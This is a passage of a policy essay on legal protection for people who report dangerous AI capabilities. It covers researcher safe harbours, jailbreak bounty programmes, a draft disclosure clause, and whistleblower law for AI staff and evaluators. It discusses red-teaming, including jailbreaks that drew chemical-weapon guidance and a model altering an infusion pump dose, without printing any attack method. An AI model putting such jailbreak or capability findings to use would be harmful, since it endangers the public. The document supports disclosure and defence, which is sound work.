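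This objection is strong against immunity but much weaker against a limit on using the report. Under such a limit, the clinic in the earlier example could still sue the developer and obtain its original test records, even if the developer had sent copies to the coordinator. The clinic would lose only the report and anything the developer wrote specially for it. That loss matters because plaintiffs want a clear account of what the developer knew, but the developer might not have written one if it had expected a plaintiff to read it.

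Full immunity is also less necessary for capability reports than for incident reports. A company that reports an incident may already have harmed someone and needs protection from the consequences. When a company reports a capability early, usually nobody has been harmed yet. It mainly fears that officials will overreact and that the report will be used against it later. Officials can address the first fear by promising not to withdraw a model because of a provisional report alone, and limiting how the report can be used addresses most of the second.

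To keep the protection, the company should have to report within the deadline, tell the truth, answer follow-up questions and preserve the underlying evidence. Most importantly, it should have to take the precautions it has agreed with the coordinator. Suppose the developer promises in March to block attacks on clinics before it releases the model, then releases it without doing so. A clinic harmed by such an attack should be able to use the March report against the developer in court. If the developer kept its promise but a criminal got round the safeguard, the clinic could not use the report, but it could still try to prove with other evidence that the safeguard was inadequate.

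These limits have to bind state officials and private plaintiffs too, or the company's lawyers will still advise it not to report. A federal agency cannot bind them by promising not to act. Congress probably could, by writing the limits into a statute that applies in both state and federal courts. Until it does, a developer can reduce its risk by keeping the first notice short and factual and leaving out guesses about who was at fault, since the coordinator can warn people without them.

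## Protecting outside researchers and civil society groups who report

Outside researchers usually have no lawyers to advise them, and they often break a developer's rules just by running a test. The university team in the Model B example would face contract terms when it opened an account, computer-misuse and copyright law when it ran its tests, and export and secrecy laws when it reported a result. A developer can remove some of these risks, but others need a change in government policy or a new law.

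### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that looking for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, even if the person intends to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported such findings, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Longpre and Appel add that terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" also deter researchers. A team that uses a script to send a model thousands of test questions could plausibly break the rule on data collection.

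A developer could sue a researcher for breach of contract, but closing the researcher's account is much easier because it doesn't require a court's permission. The researcher may then lose access before finishing the tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes account closure as an implicit threat against independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. Companies often carry out this threat, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The study behind the brief assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

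Developers can remove this risk by exempting good-faith testers from their terms. A legislature could require this exemption, but a prosecutor has no authority over a private contract. Developers also have to build the exemption into the software that detects misuse, which may otherwise close a researcher's account before any employee reviews the case.

### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies both to people who access a computer without authorisation and to people who exceed the access they have. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding access. The Supreme Court eased that worry in 2021, when it ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to obtain information do not break this law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose.

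The Justice Department went further in May 2022. Prosecutors now decline most cases based only on violations of contractual limits on access, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). They are also not supposed to charge good-faith security research, which the department defines as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability".

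The rule on contracts helps capability researchers more than the rule on research does. Model B had no security flaw, so the university team may not have been doing "security research". But the team used an account it had paid for and attacked its own practice network, so at worst it broke the developer's terms. Ilona Cohen is the legal and policy chief of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws. She says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and was still waiting in January 2026.

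The department can withdraw its policy at any time, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing under the same act. A developer can offer firmer protection by authorising the testing in advance, because authorised access is not an offence. But it can authorise access only to its own computers. If the team had used Model B on a real clinic's network, it would have needed the clinic's permission.

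Only a legislature can create a defence that holds against everyone, but that defence may be very narrow. A draft British defence would protect about 300 of 69,600 security professionals, according to an analysis reported in June by *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the researcher-protection project Disclose.io. The draft covers only UK nationals with a particular professional charter, and only when they scan systems. Some members of the House of Lords have proposed a clause that would require ministers to report on whether good-faith researchers need a statutory defence. By early September the committee had not reached that clause, *Policy Pulse* reported. Latvia's defence ministry consulted in August on adding a safe harbour for researchers to the country's cybersecurity law.

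### Copyright rules on bypassing technical controls

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another exemption so they could test whether generative AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or otherwise harmful material. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, supported them and cited academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on their work. Opponents argued that the proposed wording was broad enough to include Blu-ray players, and that an exemption was premature while legislators were still working on AI.

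The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Office found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their online platforms, which an exemption would not change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes part of this reasoning, because the Office also concluded that several common research methods, including using prompts that get past a model's safeguards and opening a new account after a ban, do not breach section 1201.

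These conclusions depend on the researcher's method, so they help people who look for capabilities as much as people who look for flaws. They probably do not help anyone who breaks encryption for research unrelated to security. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may still be breaching the developer's terms.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* proposes renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, whose renewal is opposed, so security researchers will probably keep theirs until October 2030. The first comments on new and expanded exemptions are due on 7 December 2026, and any exemptions granted would start in October 2027.

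A developer can remove the copyright risk for its own models by giving permission. The Librarian can remove it for three years at a time, and Congress can remove it permanently. When the Librarian refused the exemption in 2024, she urged Congress to look at research on AI security and trustworthiness more broadly, because a copyright rule was poorly suited to the issue.

### Export controls

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. If a model explains how to make a controlled item and a researcher emails the answer to a colleague abroad, US law may treat the email as an export that needs a licence. Showing the answer to a foreign student inside the United States can also count as an export, so a university group with members from several countries could break the rules by discussing it in an ordinary team meeting.

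The main US export rules generally exempt information that is already published and research results that the authors are free to publish. This gives researchers a perverse incentive to publish everything, because those who agree to keep a finding secret while defenders prepare may lose the exemption.

Permission from the developer makes no difference here. The Commerce Department could solve much of the problem with a standing licence that lets finders send results to a coordinator, the developer and named defenders. Congress would have to act for the protection to outlast a change of administration. The problem may grow because the government, according to the law firm Jones Walker, is becoming more willing to regulate AI by capability rather than by hardware.

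### Nuclear and defence secrets

US law on nuclear secrets is stricter because it can apply to information that never came from the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it. If a model worked out a correct design detail from public textbooks, that detail might therefore be secret even though nobody had leaked it.

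Courts have never settled how far this rule extends. In 1979, the government obtained a temporary order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had pieced the information together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

A researcher usually cannot tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and emailing the answer to an expert who can check it might spread secret information. The main criminal provisions require that a person intend to harm the United States or help another country, or have reason to believe this will result. A careful report to the Energy Department is therefore unlikely to end in prosecution, but a graduate student may not want to take even a small risk. The safest course is to stop the test, make no further copies,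 and tell the coordinator by telephone that the output exists without repeating its contents. The same applies if a model reproduces what looks like a classified military document.

The Energy and Justice Departments could publish instructions for this situation and promise not to pursue people who follow them. Changing what counts as secret would take an act of Congress. In June, *Policy Pulse* reported that the White House cyber office was building a disclosure framework for sensitive dual-use findings generated by AI. These instructions would fit well in that framework.

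### When proving a capability would be a crime

Researchers could break the law by testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. US law requires laboratories to register before they handle certain pathogens, and bans making the smallpox virus without federal authority, so a biologist who followed a model's instructions for making a dangerous virus could be committing a crime. So could a chemist who made a nerve agent to check a recipe, or a security researcher who attacked a working hospital to see whether a model could get in.

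Legislators should leave this risk in place, because the test could cause the harm the report is meant to prevent. Coordinators should instead accept reports without final proof. The finder can describe how complete the instructions are, ask a specialist to judge them, or test a harmless substitute. A licensed laboratory can do any remaining testing the coordinator thinks necessary.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the developer now called SpaceXAI redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He could show that the answers deserved attention without building one. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

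### What developers' programmes accept

O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers set up clear procedures for independent researchers to report dual-use capabilities, modelled on policies for reporting software vulnerabilities. Developers' reporting policies still mostly cover vulnerabilities. OpenAI, for example, invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" in its systems.

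Some developers also accept reports of jailbreaks, but in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route. Both paid bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants needed the developer's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They could not see the criteria the developer used to grade submissions, and they needed its consent to discuss their findings elsewhere. It was also unclear whether they could warn a second company whose model had the same weakness.

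Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model was much more open. Anyone could submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme did not pay participants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up this programme after the forced withdrawal of Fable 5. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that details of a biological weapon stay dangerous for longer than a cyber jailbreak that the developer can block.

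Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no disclosure programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Users can mark a single answer as unsafe with these buttons, but they can't explain a method that works on many questions.

HackerOne's safe harbour comes closest to covering capabilities. HackerOne (2026) launched it in January for companies that use its platform. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith AI researchers, exempts them from conflicting terms of service, and will say publicly that it authorised the work if someone else sues. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also covers bypassing technical protections, which deals with the copyright problem for the company's own systems.

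The statement has three gaps for capability reports:

- It covers testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A developer that sells a model for its hacking skill can hardly call that skill unintended.
- The researcher must use the results mainly to protect the AI system or its users. A warning about Model B would mainly protect clinics that may never have used it.
- It applies to research "reported to us". A researcher who tells only a government coordinator may get no protection.

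HackerOne probably did not mean to exclude such reports, and a friendly company could interpret the wording to cover them, but researchers need protection most when the company is unfriendly.

| Protection or programme | Security flaw | Jailbreak | Capability of a model working as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Yes | Unclear | Not as research, but prosecutors decline most cases based only on breaking terms |
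| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Yes | Weapons-related, for accepted participants | Not clearly |
| Anthropic | Yes | Weapons-related, for accepted participants; cyber on Fable 5, for anyone | Not clearly |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Yes, where a programme exists | No | Not clearly |

### Ten state bills without a safe harbour

State legislators could have closed some of these gaps when they wrote their AI laws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. By August, four of them were law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the bills restricts researchers or makes them liable, but none contains a safe harbour for them.

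Disclose.io is concerned about an indirect effect of the bills. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, which gives those developers one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner gave permission. California's wording covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, which excludes most authorised tests, though perhaps not one that an AI agent runs by itself.

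Disclose.io accepts that an authorised test would never cause harm on the scale that these laws treat as catastrophic, but argues that developers will respond to the laws by restricting any ability that could in theory lead to such harm. It presents this effect as an inference, and points out that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The laws may therefore change little. Even so, a researcher whose requests are refused may underestimate what a more persistent attacker could get from the model.

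Connecticut's law is the best of the ten on this point, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. A developer therefore has no legal reason to count an authorised test as an attack. But the developer can still close the tester's account. A state could prevent that by requiring large developers to accept capability reports from outsiders and forbidding them to punish people who report in good faith.

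### Terms for a usable safe harbour

Longpre and Appel summarise a model for such a rule from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper they co-wrote. Each developer would publish rules of engagement for testers and a policy that covers safety problems as well as security flaws. Testers who follow the rules would be exempt from liability, and the developer would promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester broke them. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters because a researcher would struggle to prove good intentions.

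HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide adds three principles. Protection should apply by default, including to work done before the researcher contacted the company. The company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it should not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. GitHub, which hosts software projects, also promises not to report good-faith researchers to the police and to share their identities only with their written permission.

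A clause for capability reports could combine these ideas as follows:

| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Covered conduct | We authorise good-faith testing of our models for flaws and for abilities that could seriously harm security or public safety, whether or not a safeguard has failed. Our terms of service do not restrict this testing. |
| Conditions | Testers attack only systems that they own or have permission to attack. They avoid harm to others, collect no more dangerous output than they need, and do not demand payment for reporting. |
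| Notice | Testers report to us or to a recognised coordinator within seven days of documenting a result. We reply within five working days. Testers may publish their general conclusions after 90 days, or sooner if attackers are already using the capability. |
| Non-retaliation | We will not sue testers, report them to the police or close their accounts for this work. If our software closes an account by mistake, we will restore it within two working days. |
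| Third parties | Testers may warn other developers and affected defenders. We cannot authorise tests on other people's systems, but we will confirm our own permission if anyone takes legal action. |

The clause also needs someone to settle disputes. The coordinator could appoint a person to decide each dispute within perhaps ten working days, and the company and the tester would both agree to accept the decision.

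Longpre and Appel pair their terms for developers with a checklist for outside evaluators, which is meant to help them test in good faith and report responsibly. For someone looking for a dangerous capability, that would mean roughly the following:

1. Before testing, save a dated copy of the developer's policy and get written permission from the owner of any other system involved.
2. Write down what result would be enough to report, and stop when it appears.
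3. Keep complete logs outside the developer's service, and delete any personal data that the test did not need.
4. Send a standard report that states how often the result occurred and which other models may have the same ability.
5. Keep dangerous details out of the report, and agree with the recipient on who may see them.

Saving the policy takes a minute and could matter a great deal, since a company can change its website after a dispute begins.

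### Testing the clause on an invented case

Suppose a biomedical engineer buys a second-hand infusion pump, the machine that delivers drugs to hospital patients. She connects it to Model C, a public model, through an ordinary paid account. In six of ten attempts, Model C finds a previously unknown flaw in the pump and changes the dose. It never refuses, and she uses no jailbreak. On the third day, the model developer's software detects an attack on medical equipment and closes her account. She opens another and repeats the test. The next day, she reports the result to a coordinator and to the developer, and reports the flaw to the pump's manufacturer, whose lawyers threaten to sue.

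The engineer's work on the pump currently has more legal protection than her work on Model C. She was looking for a security flaw in a device she owned, and the Justice Department's policy and the existing copyright exemption are meant for that kind of research. Her finding about Model C describes an ability rather than a security flaw, so the research part of the department's policy may not apply. Even if Model C's developer had adopted HackerOne's statement, it could argue that the ability was intended or that the warning was mainly for hospitals.

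Under the proposed clause, the test is covered conduct, and the developer must restore her account within two days. She did not need to open the second account, but doing so does not remove her protection, because the terms of service do not restrict the testing. She also reported on time. The developer cannot stop the manufacturer from suing, but it can confirm that it authorised her use of the model.

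Now suppose the manufacturer ignores her, and after three weeks she posts a video of the pump changing its dose. The video does not show how the model did it, and there is no sign of attackers using the flaw. She has broken the 90-day rule. The developer could fairly leave her out of its next testing programme, but it should not be able to treat the original test as unauthorised, because a careful lawyer would advise her not to start testing if one later mistake could undo all her protection.

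If she had connected Model C to a pump in use on a ward, however, the clause should not protect her, even if the hospital had agreed. She would have risked a patient's life and broken the conditions.

### Reporting through an intermediary

Many people who notice a dangerous capability never run a test. A fraud helpline might hear from dozens of callers who describe the same convincing synthetic voice. A virologist might recognise that an AI's answer posted online is correct, and a journalist might receive a leaked test result. These people often have no account with the developer, no logs and no lawyer. They are also unlikely to gain access to the most capable models. *Policy Pulse* notes that OpenAI and Google give advanced cyber abilities only to defenders they vetted, and that neither had published its criteria by September.

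An intermediary can handle the parts of reporting that outside researchers and civil society groups cannot handle themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish and would pay the finder a reward from a fund supported by the developers. They see FLARE-AI as a start because it can send reports into CERT/CC's existing process.

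A similar intermediary could handle capability reports from people without technical evidence, such as staff at a helpline that has no model, laboratory or legal budget. The helpline would first telephone the intermediary and describe what it had heard, without sending recordings. A lawyer at the intermediary would check whether privacy or secrecy law limited what the helpline could share. The intermediary's testers would then try to reproduce the capability, using accounts that the developer had agreed not to close. If they succeeded, the intermediary would submit the report in its own name and later tell the helpline what had happened.

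Journalists need a different arrangement, because they will not accept a permanent ban on publishing and may have to protect a source. An intermediary could check a claim for them without asking who supplied it, and advise them which details could help an attacker. The journalist would decide what to publish. Some would publish sooner than defenders wanted, but they might do that without the intermediary too, and they would know less about which details were dangerous.

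Intermediaries can't remove every risk. A court may order one to hand over its records, so it should keep as few names as possible. It also can't excuse a crime the finder has already committed or force a developer to act. FAR.AI has personal contacts at several developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies still dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to verify submitters' identities, which would put off people who need to stay anonymous. An intermediary could verify only people who ask for restricted material and accept warnings from anyone else.

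The intermediary needs legal protection too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 could cover some of the cyber threat information the intermediary passes on, but *Policy Pulse* reports that Congress has extended the act's liability protections only to 11 December 2026.

### Does a safe harbour shelter misuse?

Developers can object that an attacker and a researcher may type the same requests. If a company promises not to act against good-faith testing, a criminal it catches could claim to be a researcher. Staff who monitor for misuse would have to investigate each claim while the person kept using the model. A genuine researcher might also publish too much, which non-disclosure agreements exist partly to prevent.

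The conditions address part of this objection. Someone who has attacked a stranger's network or tried to sell a finding has broken the conditions and has no protection. A developer could also suspend an account immediately if there were specific evidence of harm, as long as a person reviewed the decision within two days. Criminals already use these models without a safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the armed Islamist group, trains its members in jailbreaking. A ban on testing does little to stop such groups, but it discourages people who obey rules.

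Refusing to protect researchers also has dangers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks publish them on social media rather than accept indefinite silence. Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could lead someone to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Narrower non-disclosure agreements would reduce both dangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and warn governments and other developers at any time.

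A dishonest person could still collect dangerous material under the protection of the clause and decide later whether to report it or sell it. The seven-day limit helps only if someone finds out that the person has a result. This risk seems worth taking for cyber tests on the researcher's own equipment, because attackers can run the same tests anyway and defenders gain a lot from the extra reports. A single leaked result about biological or chemical weapons could do far more harm, so developers could reasonably ask researchers in those fields to register a short test plan with a coordinator before they begin. Registration would exclude some capable newcomers, so anyone who came across a dangerous answer by accident should still be able to report it without registering.

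## Protecting company staff and contracted evaluators who report

Company staff and contracted evaluators can discover a dangerous capability months before outside researchers can try the model. They also depend on the developer more than outsiders do, for their pay, shares, visas or access. Whistleblower laws are meant to protect people in this position, but many cover only reports of illegal conduct, and it is usually legal to have a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

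### Why whistleblower law often does not apply

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for making certain reports. In the United States, which reports qualify depends partly on the state. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* contrasts California, whose general law protects people who disclose illegal acts, with New York, where disclosing a serious and specific risk to public health or safety can also qualify. California's general law would protect an engineer who told the state that her employer illegally underpaid its cleaners, but not one who warned that the company's new model could shut down a hospital, unless the company had also broken a law.

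New duties on companies narrow this gap. Once a developer has to report something, keeping quiet is a violation, and staff can report that violation under ordinary whistleblower law. A ban on false safety statements has the same effect. But defenders may also need to hear about a capability that the company has handled lawfully, and a law that covers only violations doesn't protect staff who report it.

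### Pressure from contracts, shares and visas

The public debate about AI whistleblowers dates from 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he could either sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the story.

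That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies for four promises:

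- not to ban or punish criticism about risks;
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Non-disclosure agreements can silence people even when a court would not enforce them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that an employee who is unsure of the law, or cannot face a dispute with the company, may not report. They want Congress to copy a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that bans companies from impeding reports to the agency, whether or not anyone was deterred. Under such a rule, a company would be at fault as soon as it put a clause that impedes reporting in a contract.

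Shares are harder to protect. According to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, leaving about $240,000 to $310,000 in cash. Suppose a company illegally fires this engineer, who is out of work for a year, and a court awards double back pay but counts only cash. The award would be $480,000 to $620,000, roughly what the engineer would have earned that year. It would not replace shares due to vest (become the engineer's own) in later years. US courts have not settled whether unvested shares count toward such awards.

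Many engineers also work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. A worker on an H-1B visa, the most common kind, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A lawsuit takes much longer. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting visa holders who make a credible showing of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. Workers should not have to win their case first, because most would have left the country by then.

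Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Whoever has to prove the reason for a dismissal will therefore often lose, so the burden of proof is one of the most important parts of any whistleblower law.

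### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 and the EU's rules are in force, but the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is only a bill. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wants stronger protection than the general whistleblowing law of 1998 provides.

| | California (SB 53) | US federal bill | EU directive and AI Act | UK (1998 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | All employees for reporting violations; only those responsible for critical safety incidents for reporting lawful dangers | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff, job applicants; also helpers, colleagues and relatives | Employees, agency workers and some contractors |
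| **Which concerns qualify** | Violations of SB 53; a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law involving AI; substantial and specific dangers to which the company has not responded appropriately | Breaches of the AI Act that have happened or are very likely | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and a few others |
| **Who may receive the report** | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | A manager or colleague who can investigate, a regulator, law enforcement, Congress | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | The employer or a listed regulator; others under stricter conditions |
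| **Belief required** | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest; more for outside reports |
| **Remedy** | Damages, legal fees, court orders against retaliation; fines up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Uncapped compensation; interim relief for some dismissed employees |

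### California's law

SB 53's whistleblower section, as FindLaw publishes it, helps employees most with the burden of proof. An employee has to show only that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent protected reports.

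The protection for reporting lawful dangers is much narrower. It applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the term could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a generous interpretation by the state could make up for much of the law's weakness, but an employee deciding now whether to report can't rely on that.

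The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who expects 49 deaths does not qualify, nor does one who expects hundreds of deaths across separate incidents. Few engineers could estimate the death toll of a capability that nobody has used yet. New York's general law, by contrast, can protect someone who reports a danger to one person.

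For dual-use capabilities, the worst gap in SB 53 is that it counts cyberattacks only if they happen without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the law therefore does not cover a model that attacks on a person's instructions, however large the attack. Yet hospitals and banks need to prepare for criminals who use models as tools. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends leaving the types of risk open. It comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger laws.

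Employers could object that an open definition would let staff turn any disagreement about a product into a legal claim. But the reasonable-belief requirement would exclude the weakest complaints, and a confidential report to an official does far less damage than a newspaper story. The objection is stronger against protecting people who go public. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect them, even when danger is imminent.

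Amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

A report to the attorney general may achieve little even if the law protects the person who makes it. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over risks from dual-use AI capabilities. The attorney general would at least need a way to pass the finding to a coordinator who could alert defenders.

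### The federal bill

The federal bill would protect far more people than SB 53 does when they report dangers that break no law, because it has no "covered employee" test and sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. It would also cover independent contractors and reports to members of Congress.

Its main weakness is a phrase about the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues explain that an employee would have to prove that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could hold two meetings about a dangerous model, call that its response, and argue that the employee had no protection. Removing the phrase would leave wording that already protects federal employees and that courts have interpreted for three decades.

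The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. Since the main AI reporting duties are in state law, an employee who told officials that a developer had violated SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection, unless the violation also created a substantial danger.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that senators of both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 and sent it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* reports that more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass it that June. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, did not include it among enacted laws on 3 August 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. Unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027,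 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Europe and Britain

The AI Act extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the act, with effect from August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool through which people can report such breaches anonymously, in any official EU language, and without first telling their employer.

Because the directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen, an employee can report before a developer releases a model. It also covers people who learn of a breach at another organisation through their work. People who report can go public without losing protection if officials fail to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. Once an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm had nothing to do with the report.

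But a dangerous capability is not itself a breach of the AI Act. If a developer assesses a model's risks properly and takes adequate precautions, staff have nothing to report under the directive's minimum rules, even if a warning would help hospitals. EU countries may protect more kinds of reports. Irish law, for example, also covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety.

British law has covered reports of such dangers since 1998, so a worker does not have to show that a model is illegal. The difficulty is finding the right recipient. Reports to regulators on an official list qualify for protection more easily than reports to other outsiders, so the government would have to add a new coordinator to that list.

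In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told members of Parliament why they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions about that evidence straight afterwards. In November, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) named insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework and recommended closing it. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote on 30 November that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles that day, but Parliament must turn them into law before they can protect anyone.

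### Contracted evaluators

An evaluator's staff may have better evidence than anyone except the developer. They can see that a developer published only the favourable results, designed a test that was bound to understate a capability, or released a model despite alarming findings. But they work for the evaluator, not the developer. Gitau and colleagues conclude that they would not be "covered individuals" in relation to the developer under the federal bill. Some evaluators work through unpaid partnerships, so they would not count as the developer's contractors either. SB 53 does not protect evaluators' staff from the developer.

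Congress has dealt with similar gaps before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies, but officials interpreted it so narrowly that they dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law also covered contractors' employees. To avoid the same problem, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any person or organisation with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

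That change would help, but back pay and reinstatement are remedies for losing a job, and an evaluator that reports a client is more likely to lose the next contract. Suppose an evaluator earns 40% of its income from one developer, and the developer does not invite it back after a critical report. The developer can say that it wanted a different kind of test, and no court will order it to share its next model. The EU directive addresses part of this problem. It protects organisations connected with the person who reports and treats cancelling a contract early as possible retaliation, but it does not oblige anyone to sign a new contract.

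The contract itself can give evaluators more protection. Terms such as these would let an evaluator report without breaking its agreement:

1. **Right to report.** Nothing in this agreement prevents the evaluator or its staff from giving a recognised coordinator, in confidence, evidence that a model could seriously harm security or public safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law.
2. **Notice.** The evaluator tells the developer about the finding and may report it 72 hours later without the developer's consent. It may report at once if waiting could put lives at risk or lead to the loss of evidence.
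3. **Content.** The report leaves out source code, model weights and training methods. The developer may add a reply but may not edit the report.
4. **Payment.** The developer pays the full fee whatever the evaluator finds or reports.
5. **Access.** The developer will not end the evaluator's access early because of a report. If it ends or declines to renew the agreement within a year of one, it gives the coordinator its reasons in writing.
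6. **Staff.** The evaluator will not punish its own employees for using these rights, and they may report even if their managers disagree.
7. **Evidence.** Both sides keep the test logs for two years.

The fifth term cannot guarantee an evaluator another contract, but a coordinator that received several such explanations from one developer would notice a pattern. The sixth matters because an evaluator's managers may also want to keep a client happy.

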